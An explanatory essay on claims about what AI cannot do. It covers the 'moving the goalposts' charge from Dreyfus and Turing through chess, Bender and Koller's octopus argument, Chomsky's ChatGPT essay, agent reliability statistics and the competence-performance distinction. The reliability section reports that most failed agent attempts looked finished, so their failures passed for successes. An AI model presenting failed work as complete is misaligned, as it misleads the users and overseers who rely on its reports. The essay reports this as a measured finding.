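# Arguments about what AI cannot do: the "moving the goalposts" charge and legitimate skepticism

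## The accusation and its history

Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern limit claims, meaning claims that machines cannot do some particular thing, such as play good chess, understand a sentence or prove a new theorem. When a machine later does the thing, or passes a test that people had accepted as a substitute for it, critics often reply that the test didn't measure what matters. Their opponents then accuse them of moving the goalposts. This accusation is nearly as old as the field, and it is sometimes fair.

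An early exchange began in 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and told how a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of the best-known programs. Within about two years Dreyfus played a new program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with his sentence about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that the newsletter had misquoted him, since he had stated a fact about existing programs and predicted nothing. The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert, who had arranged the game, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). If a digital computer behaved intelligently tomorrow, he asked, would Dreyfus say that his denial had still been true on the day he made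 it? Papert also guessed that Dreyfus would next concede that Greenblatt's program played respectable tournament chess, but object that it had not won the world championship and did not think like a human.

In the exchange, a skeptic states a limit on what AI can do, a system exceeds it, a harder requirement follows, and the skeptic is accused of moving the goalposts. But the harder requirement came from Papert, who attributed it to his opponent.

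Moving the goalposts is an informal fallacy, meaning that the fault lies in how someone handles evidence rather than in the logical form of what they say. Someone makes a claim and accepts, openly or by implication, a criterion that would refute it. When another person produces evidence that meets the criterion, the first dismisses it and asks for something else, usually something harder, without conceding that the criterion was met. The failure to concede this makes the move a fallacy. A critic who says "the machine did what I said it couldn't, and I now think I chose a poor test" has changed the criterion without committing the fallacy, although the new criterion may still be a bad one.

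The charge therefore applies only when the person who set an earlier criterion is the one who later changes it. This is easy to miss in public arguments. If one skeptic says that a machine will never win at chess and another is unimpressed when it does, an onlooker can mistake them for a single group that changed its mind.

Dreyfus's case shows why it matters to check the original wording. In context, his sentence about amateur chess is what he said it was. It closes a review of existing programs and ends with a jibe at Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. But the same paper also claims a limit. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas, put chess in one where he expected digital computers to make only a little progress, and wrote that "the boundary is near". He could not have moved the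 goalposts, because he never said how well a program would have to play to show that the boundary lay further off. That omission was the flaw in his claim, and Papert complained about it.

Most of today's quarrels concern language models. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. By adding each prediction to the passage and predicting again, it can write an answer, a computer program or a proof. Developers train it further so that it follows instructions and works through hard problems. A prompt is the text the model receives, including the question and any instructions, examples or documents that come with it. A model that fails under one prompt may succeed when the prompt is worded differently. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. As with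 a school exam, the score stands in for some ability, and people can disagree about how well it does so.

### Turing's list and Tesler's theorem

Claims about what machines could never do were common even when the world had only a handful of computers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing then answered nine objections. He called one group "arguments from various disabilities", in which the critic grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but claims that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X include being kind, telling right from wrong, using words properly, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream,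 and doing something really new.

Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for these statements, and he thought they were generalizing from the machines they knew. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, made for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and had concluded that machines must be like that. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the supposed limits to the tiny memories of familiar machines, and thought that complaining that a machine lacks diversity of behaviour was just a way of saying that it lacks storage.

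Turing rejected other items on the list by examining what they meant. Critics who claimed that machines cannot make mistakes, for example, had confused two kinds of error. An abstract machine, the kind that philosophers discuss, cannot make what Turing called errors of functioning, because by definition it never malfunctions. But a machine that draws general conclusions from experience will sometimes draw false ones, which Turing called errors of conclusion.

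Turing also foresaw how critics would respond to a success. He wrote that someone who shows that a machine can do one of these things and describes the method "will not make much of an impression", because the method has to be mechanical and so will seem "really rather base". His example was the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines surprised him all the time, often because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He did not expect this to silence the critic, who would answer that the surprise came from a creative mental act on Turing's part and reflected no credit on the machine. That answer no longer addresses surprise and returns to the question of consciousness. By the definition above, this imaginary critic has moved the goalposts. A real critic might fairly have protested that the claim was never about surprises caused by careless arithmetic.

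A critic can avoid the charge by stating a demanding criterion at the outset. Turing quoted a 1949 lecture by Professor Jefferson, who would not grant that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Anyone who held that view in 1949 could later dismiss a machine's sonnet without changing their criterion. But no performance, however good, can show that a machine meets it. Turing replied that the same standard, taken strictly, leaves each of us unable to tell whether anyone else thinks.

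Turing took a side in the dispute, and he worded most of his opponents' objections himself. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, later said that Turing had meant the paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make philosophers and scientists take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently.

About twenty years later, the computer scientist Larry Tesler put the complaint into one line. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter cited it in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), and it now circulates as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, an online list of his adages and coinages, Tesler gives his own version as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular wording is about what people count as part of a research field, and such labels change for many mundane reasons. Tesler's wording is about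 the concept of intelligence. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

Writers now use the term "AI effect" for this tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Other observers described it without Tesler's motive. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote of an "odd paradox" in which other domains absorbed AI's practical successes, leaving researchers with only the problems they had not yet solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as just computation. Turing's critic, who had a low opinion of mechanical methods, had done the same half a century earlier.

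McCorduck's pattern can arise without any prejudice against machines. In 1965 Dreyfus listed a machine that could read ordinary print among the field's broken promises, and joked that the horizon was receding. Decades later the magazine American Heritage included reading machines for the blind among practical applications that are "sometimes called artificial intelligence". By then these machines were useful products, and their buyers had no reason to care which research field they came from.

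Loose definitions also account for some of the drift. The proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name did not define intelligence, as Timothy Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Research groups used particular abilities, such as reasoning or language use, as their working definition, and what counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded. A blog post, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), describes a recent example in which a friend of the writer said over dinner that the new language models impressed him, then asserted that they were clearly not intelligent. The writer thought of the old saying, but concluded only that the meaning of "intelligent" depends on how people use the word, and that ordinary words are vague. Even "water" is vague about how many minerals it may contain.

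The remarks of Tesler, McCorduck and Brooks are some evidence, but they come from people close to the field, and AI researchers have an interest in getting credit for their work. None of the remarks is based on a count of the cases in which the public kept calling a machine's ability intelligent. Psychologists have since looked for the effect in experiments.

### Chess

People wrote down their expectations for computer chess long before machines played it well. The Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves* describes the hope in the late 1940s that a computer that could play chess might also solve other problems that seemed to need human intelligence. The mathematician Claude Shannon shared this hope in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) and anticipated the later argument. He wrote that because people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, a machine that played well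 would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

Shannon also explained how such a machine might work by looking a few moves ahead and scoring each resulting position with a rough formula. It could not play out every possible game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. At a million games a second, choosing the first move would take more than 10<sup>90</sup> years. The formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or a knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The machine would then choose the move that leads to the highest score if the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the machine.

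Dreyfus argued that this approach would not go far. In his view, a strong human chess player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, guided by cues at the edge of awareness, and then "counts out" the moves one by one, whereas a program can only count out. Because the possibilities multiply so fast, the program has to discard most of them unexamined. To discard the right ones, it must determine, for instance, whether a piece is in danger. But that depends on the whole position, including features that themselves depend on which pieces are in danger. He concluded that a program would either use crude definitions and play poorly, or get stuck in circular definitions and never produce a move.

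Papert's best reply was that Dreyfus ignored differences in quantity. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the weak ones of the first decade, and never asked what a machine a million times larger might do.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that no chess program would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. If invited to play, it might say that chess bored it and that it would rather talk about poetry. He labelled this a personal opinion that might change. Experts remained divided for years. In 1984, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. Five years later, two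 machines from Carnegie Mellon University beat respected grandmasters, and IBM began the project that became Deep Blue. Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon had predicted in 1957 that this would take ten years.

The winning method was close to Shannon's. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, Deep Blue reviewed the possible moves, rated them with a scoring system that a chess expert had helped to devise, and played the one with the best prospects. The article also describes a strange sacrifice in which Kasparov thought he saw a sign of human intelligence. He had given the machine too much credit, because one of the engineers revealed long afterwards that the program had failed to settle on a best move and had picked one at random, under a safeguard meant to keep it playing.

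In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis revisited Hofstadter's prediction after Kasparov won an earlier match against Deep Blue, in 1996. Davis had found the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, and he now called it "thoroughly disproved". Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone, yet it could not explain what checkmate is or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. But Davis also held that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find the machine's weaknesses. He added that the essential point about abstract reasoning would remain even if a later program overcame that advantage. Davis conceded that the prediction had failed, so he did not commit the fallacy. However, he had counted a human win as support for the deeper point and ruled out in advance that a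 human loss, which came in the next match, would count against it.

In February 1996, after Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the press, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but chess could be played without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He now ranked chess below music and literature. After the 1997 match, a critic in The American Scholar went further and argued that the computer "does not play chess at all". According to American Heritage, most people simply took the result to show that chess came down to a mass of calculation.

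These responses can be read as evasion. While machines played chess badly, critics cited their play as evidence of their limits, and Dreyfus told the story of the ten-year-old who beat a chess program in two separate papers. After a machine beat the champion, critics stopped treating chess as a mark of thought and turned to music and literature. Saying that Deep Blue does not play chess at all looks like an attempt to avoid admitting even that it won, unless the critic had always used "playing" to mean something only people do.

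The same remarks can be read as a lesson about chess. Until the 1990s, everyone who played at that level was human and could also explain checkmate and talk about poetry, so it was reasonable to suppose that these abilities came together. Deep Blue could play chess but do neither of the other things. A person who then concludes that chess requires less than it seemed to has learned something, and need not have changed what they mean by thinking. Papert made much the same point in 1968 about a checkers program, writing that its great scientific value lay in showing that a very simple algorithm can sometimes match the results of the "holistic", "intuitive" human mind. He found this encouraging for AI, whereas Hofstadter took the lesson as a reason to think less of chess.

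Hofstadter said that the progress of chess machines had persuaded him to think less of chess. An honest learner might say this, but so might someone guarding human uniqueness. His view of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov also changed. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him asking "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", because he thought its play revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. In a later interview, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he counted beating Kasparov among the "unreachable goals" whose achievement had shaken his belief that machines would not rival human intelligence for hundreds of years.

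## What a claim that AI cannot do something commits its maker to

Like Dreyfus's claim about chess, many later claims about AI's limits don't state what would refute them, partly because "AI cannot do this" can mean several things. The speaker may be reporting that a particular system fails today, predicting that a whole method will never succeed, or claiming that no machine could do it. Or they may accept that the machine does it but deny that it understands what it is doing. A machine's success can refute one of these claims without refuting the others, even if the same person made them all.

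### Four kinds of limit claim

Reports about what a present system cannot do are the easiest to check. If someone says that a particular program cannot do a particular task at all, one success proves them wrong. Dreyfus insisted that his sentence about amateur chess was a report of this kind. Such a report can be true when it is made and later go out of date, so it is poor evidence about what the next program can do.

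A claim about what a method cannot do covers every system people could build with it, however much data and computing power they add. To refute it, someone has to use the method to build a system that does what the claim ruled out. But a critic who calls text prediction the wrong approach to intelligence, without saying what text predictors will fail to do, has made no prediction that a language model could refute. The successful system must also be a fair example of the method. Developers now train most leading models on human ratings as well as on text, so a critic of text-only training can reasonably credit a model's success to the ratings. The criticism then no longer applies to the systems people use.

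The claim that no machine could do something is the boldest kind, because a single machine of any design would refute it. Establishing it requires an argument that also covers machines nobody has built, so failures alone aren't enough, however many there are. Turing noticed that his opponents rarely offered such an argument. Skeptics don't have to make this claim. For example, Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, doubts that superintelligence will arrive as soon as many AI researchers expect, but rejects the assumption that human abilities rest on mysterious mechanisms that machines could not reproduce.

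Claims about understanding are different because the people who make them concede that the machine can perform the task. An early example was Professor Jefferson's demand that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Passing a test has no bearing on such a claim unless the person making it has said what a system without understanding would get wrong. Two people who agree about every test result could also still disagree about whether a model understands, because they define meaning differently. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), if meaning is only reference, the link between a word and the thing it names, then what a text-trained model learns is meaningless. If meaning also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way a word presents its object, then the model's internal representations can arguably carry some meaning.

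That limits what the claim's maker can use as evidence, though it doesn't make the claim empty. Skeptics often cite a model's silly mistakes to show that it doesn't understand. If those mistakes are evidence against understanding, their disappearance must be at least some evidence for it.

### What a usable claim states

Other people can check a limit claim only if its maker has filled in some details:

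- Which system it concerns, including the version and how developers trained it. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that models trained only to predict text seem unable to answer when someone asks whether a sentence is grammatical, yet researchers can read the answer off the probabilities those models assign. "Language models can't judge grammar" is true or false depending on the model and on the way of asking.
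- What tools and prompts the system gets. When Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reworded instructions without changing their meaning, some models did noticeably worse. They also warn that they ran each benchmark with a single harness, the software that gives a model its tools and a way to act, and that another harness could give different results.
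- How reliably it must succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises researchers for often relying on a single run and rarely reporting how many runs lie behind a score.
- Which class of tasks it covers, and who or what decides whether an attempt succeeded.
- By what date, if it is a forecast. "Not soon" can never turn out wrong.

The class of tasks causes the most trouble, because people usually argue from examples. A skeptic presents a question that a chatbot gets wrong to represent a wide class, such as questions that need common sense. When the next version answers correctly, an enthusiast declares the claim refuted. One example can't settle the matter for either side, because the old version may have failed on very little of the class and the new one may still fail on most of it.

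Examples chosen because a system failed on them are especially misleading. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) discusses test sets whose writers try questions on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. That model then scores zero however good it is, as long as it makes any mistakes. Bowman adds that because people disagree about some answers, the same procedure could produce a test on which a careful, qualified person scores zero. It is fairer to describe the class of examples first and then let someone draw new ones from it without knowing how the system does on them.

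### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, completes a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 8, the agent has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 6% chance of succeeding all eight times. It can therefore be true both that the agent can do the task and that you can't rely on it to do so.

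Researchers call the two measures pass@k and pass^k. Which one matters depends on whether there is a reliable way to recognise a good attempt. If a computer can check proofs, one correct proof among a thousand bad ones is a success, so pass@k is the relevant measure. A customer whose refund goes to the wrong account can't choose the best of eight attempts, so pass^k matters there.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured both on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to a program. Each agent talked to a simulated customer and worked in a set of databases, and a program then checked that the agent had made exactly the right changes and no others. Every model tried every task 20 times. These are the results for three of the 18 models:

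| Model (developer) | Average success per attempt | At least one success in 20 | Success all 20 times (estimate) | Tasks never solved | Tasks always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot) | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Kimi-K3 is much less consistent. It solved almost every task at least once, but had both successes and failures on 408 of the 507, compared with only 129 for GPT-6 Astra. A skeptic looking for tasks a model can never do would have more to say about GPT-6 Astra, while someone choosing an agent to run unattended would worry more about Kimi-K3.

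In the table, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20 times out of 20 on close to half the tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have done so on only about 3 in 10,000, but the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. An average score is therefore weak evidence of reliability until someone repeats the individual tasks. Even a task that an agent never solved in 20 attempts may not be beyond it, since an agent with a 5% chance of success would fail all 20 about 36% of the time.

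How success was judged also mattered. Across 12 of the models, about 81% of the failed attempts looked finished because the agent had changed something in the databases and closed the conversation normally. Anyone who judged by the conversation alone would have counted many failures as successes.

The same gap appears in programming. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts rather than in one of three. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Their definition of reliability includes consistency, robustness and a model's ability to predict when it is likely to fail. They used only two benchmarks, one of which was cut to 26 tasks because many of the original tasks contained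 errors.

None of these figures supports a claim about a method. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current system and sets no upper bound on what it might do after more training. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, one of the smaller models, further training in their simulated offices, its average rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

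### Bender and Koller on form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that no system can learn meaning from training data that consist only of form. This is one of the best-known claims about the limits of a method. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers want to get across. In their notation it is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), and to understand an expression *e* is to recover the intent *i*. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Such a system is trained on many expressions but no intents, so they argued that no amount of text will teach it how the two pair up.

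They illustrated this with a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands but is superb at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because A supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

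Bowman thinks that the argument on its own predicts nothing about how a language model will behave on tasks carried out entirely in language. A translation program could build a detailed internal model of the world from text, consult it for every sentence, and still be working without meaning under this definition. Bender and Koller also exclude from their argument systems that learn from photographs or from examples in which people have labelled how two texts are related. Bowman found later papers that wrongly cited Bender and Koller as having shown that particular models perform badly.

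In "Climbing towards NLU", Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did make predictions of their own. They wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", which is hard to refute because they didn't say how sensitive the test had to be. An appendix is more definite. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the words "Three plus five equals" and had it continue them five times. Four of the continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This predicted that a whole method would fail, and it was wrong. By the time the paper appeared in July 2020, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much larger model also trained only to predict text, which could add two-digit numbers when the prompt included a few worked examples.

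This need not refute the main argument. A defender might say that the sum was a bad example because text contains so many sums that a model can learn addition as a pattern in form. Bender and Koller had prepared a similar answer for translation. They granted that it would seem to contradict them if programs trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as programs trained on matched translations. But they wrote that this might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Because they said this in advance, nobody can accuse them of changing the criterion later, but success at translation can no longer count against their argument.

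*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation can map a language model's word representations onto those of a vision model, accurately enough to find the right visual concept from text alone. This challenges the idea that text carries no trace of what words refer to. The result would fully answer Bender and Koller only if researchers could find the transformation without matched words and pictures, because those pairs supply the link that the octopus lacks.

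Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, reached a conclusion closer to Bender and Koller's by way of information theory. Let *M* be the meaning a speaker intends, *U* the utterance and *C* the context, and let *H* measure uncertainty. Then

*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who has only the words. The right side splits this into the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the context, and the amount that learning the context would remove. The larger the total, the lower the ceiling on how often anyone can recover the intended meaning from the words alone.

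They tried this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun that the situation makes obvious, and the task was to name the intended pronoun from the line alone. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was about 93%. A crude rule that gave the pronoun if it was there and guessed "I" otherwise scored 85%, and the language models did little better. The models were fairly small, so larger ones might get nearer the ceiling.

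No model can exceed that ceiling with the same information, and neither can a person who reads a single subtitle without seeing the programme. The limit comes from the missing context, so it shrinks when a chatbot can see the earlier conversation, which Cheng and Cotterell count as part of the context.

Some critics still claim that models don't understand language, even though models now converse fluently. Lupyan, who thinks that models have clearly learned to use language, quotes a 2025 statement by Bender and Alex Hanna that models manipulate its form "with neither understanding nor communicative intent". If a system could say all the right things and still lack communicative intent, a model's skill can't refute this claim.

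### The Chomsky essay

About three months after ChatGPT came out, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors published a broader attack in the New York Times, *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). They wrote that a breakthrough in machine understanding "has not and will not — and, we submit, cannot —" occur if programs like ChatGPT continue to dominate the field. That sentence combines a report about the past, a forecast and a claim about what a method can do. They gave no date and described no result that would show them wrong, but the essay contains some predictions that others can check.

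The most scientific of these claims is that such programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Chomsky holds that people are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages a child can learn. An impossible language breaks those limits, for instance by having rules that depend on a word's numerical position in the sentence. According to *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), the essay supported this sentence with a link to a 2020 study, which predates ChatGPT.

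Researchers have since run the comparison on newer models, and they disagree about the outcome. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, cite several papers in which models learned possible languages more efficiently than impossible ones, including a 2024 experiment with English and artificially altered versions of it. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method of a 2024 study to other languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages, and models often preferred the impossible version. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites two studies in which models did not distinguish ordinary English from English written backwards.

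Part of the disagreement is over which impossible languages count. Even *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, which sides with Chomsky, reports that models have difficulty learning randomly shuffled text, so "equal facility" is false if it covers every impossible language. The interesting cases are orderly languages with rules that no human language uses, and the evidence on those is mixed. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that nobody knows the full range of impossible languages, so any ranking of them from less to more impossible is arbitrary. Experiments continue, and *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) includes one that uses languages with rigid rules of position. The essay's prediction would have been better if it had named the languages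 it covered.

Even if Chomsky were right about this, it would not be enough to support the essay's conclusion. It would show that language models don't learn the way children do, which is important to linguists, but a program that learns English and an impossible variant equally well has still learned English.

The essay's most concrete example is the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". Chomsky and colleagues wrote that a program "may well" take it to mean that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. They could have asked ChatGPT about the sentence, but the essay reprints no such answer, though it does reprint a long conversation with ChatGPT about altering Mars to support human life. A correct answer would not strictly refute them, because they wrote only "may well". It would also show little about other sentences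 with the same structure, because this sentence and its explanation have been in a famous newspaper essay since 2023. A proper test would use new sentences with that structure.

Chomsky and colleagues also wrote that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious", because such systems describe and predict without explaining. "Always" allows no exceptions, but Williams, who links to the essay as an example of claiming that AI can't do things it can do, mentions two in mathematics from 2026. AI systems solved one of the Millennium Prize problems with a computer-checked proof, and a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Chomsky and his colleagues could reply that a program can produce a proof without understanding it, which may be true but is a different claim from the one they published.

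The essay's last charge was that ChatGPT and similar programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". The evidence was the conversation about Mars, in which ChatGPT summarised both sides and declined to give an opinion. Yet the essay also explains that the programmers had crudely restricted what ChatGPT could contribute to controversial discussions. A refusal that the company trained into ChatGPT is evidence about the product in early 2023, but it can't show what the underlying method allows.

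## When a failed test shows that an ability is missing

Many failures are as hard to interpret as ChatGPT's refusal to take sides about Mars. A system may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because something else got in the way, and the score is the same either way.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a person or animal knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Fluent English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday", and most lose their way in a sentence like "the cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was stale". Linguists attribute such lapses to limited memory and attention, not to ignorance of English grammar. But someone who speaks only English can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

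In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) recommended that researchers apply the distinction to machines as psychologists do to infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore put on puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human household. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack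 the capacity for language.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, reworded the distinction so that it doesn't depend on whether a machine knows anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, since a student who cheats does well without competence and a nervous student who knows the subject may do badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers almost always guard against inferring competence from success but rarely against inferring incompetence from failure. They put this down to a reasonable wish not to treat chatbots as people.

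The phrase "ideal conditions" is so loose that an enthusiast could use it to explain away any failure. The distinction is useful only if whoever blames an obstacle names it, so that others can remove it and repeat the test. Psychologists did this with the babies and with Nim, and got opposite results.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Millière and Rathkopf call these obstacles auxiliary factors and describe three kinds that affect language models. The test may require another skill, the model may have too little computation available while it answers, or one process inside the model may interfere with another.

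Their example of an additional demand is the gap that Lupyan noted between asking a model about grammar and reading its probabilities, which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) studied. To find out whether a model tracks the agreement between subject and verb, a researcher can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence. The alternative is to ask nothing and calculate how probable the model finds each one. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each word, given the words before it:

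*P*(*w*<sub>1</sub> … *w*<sub>*n*</sub>) = *P*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*w*<sub>2</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*w*<sub>*n*</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub> … *w*<sub>*n*−1</sub>).

One test of grammar compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Another asks the model a question about the sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Hu and Frank found that the two methods gave different results across models of different sizes, and that comparing probabilities often gave better results. Answering the question requires an explicit judgment about sentences, which a system could be unable to make even if it tracks grammar.

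The right method depends on what the critic claims the model can't do. A critic who says that it hasn't learned English grammatical agreement should look at the probabilities the model assigns. But its wrong answers are fair evidence that it would make a bad proofreader, because a proofreader has to give answers.

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. Theoretical results show that models of the current type can't solve many problems that need a sequence of steps if they must answer at once. When a prompt tells them to think step by step, they write out intermediate results that they can use later, and their scores often rise a great deal. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Researchers can control how much working a model writes, and Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 experiment by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which letting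 the model write more raised its scores on hard mathematics and science questions.

An experimental model built by Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) shows the effect without any written working. It can repeat an internal calculation as many times as the researchers choose before it produces a word. In one test item, someone putting glow sticks into jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its training hadn't changed in between, so the first answer didn't show that it was unable to solve the problem.

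Interference is harder to detect. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular addition, in which totals wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised the sums it saw. It later developed a general method, but the memorised answers kept interfering with its results on new sums until further training removed them. For a while, it did badly on the test despite containing a correct method. The researchers knew this only because they had examined the network's internal workings. Millière and Rathkopf think such inspection is the most direct way to establish that an auxiliary factor caused a failure, though they warn that researchers can find a convincing structure inside a network even when that structure contributes little to what the network does.

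### Disputes about fair comparison

Many claims about what AI can't do are comparisons with what people can do. Such a comparison is only as good as the match between the two tests. Firestone gives two examples from image recognition. In the first, changes too small for people to notice can make a program call a picture of a cat a dog. But when researchers designed the changes to fool programs that received images through a simulated human retina, the altered cats also looked like dogs to people who saw them briefly. In the second, a program confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people given a similar choice agreed with it more often than chance would predict.

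Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2022) compared people with language models on sentences that have one clause nested inside another. In "the keys that the man near the doors is holding are rusty", the reader has to connect "are" with "keys" across two other nouns and a verb. People did better than the models. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. Andrew Lampinen (2023) therefore put a few worked examples in the models' prompts in place of the training. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

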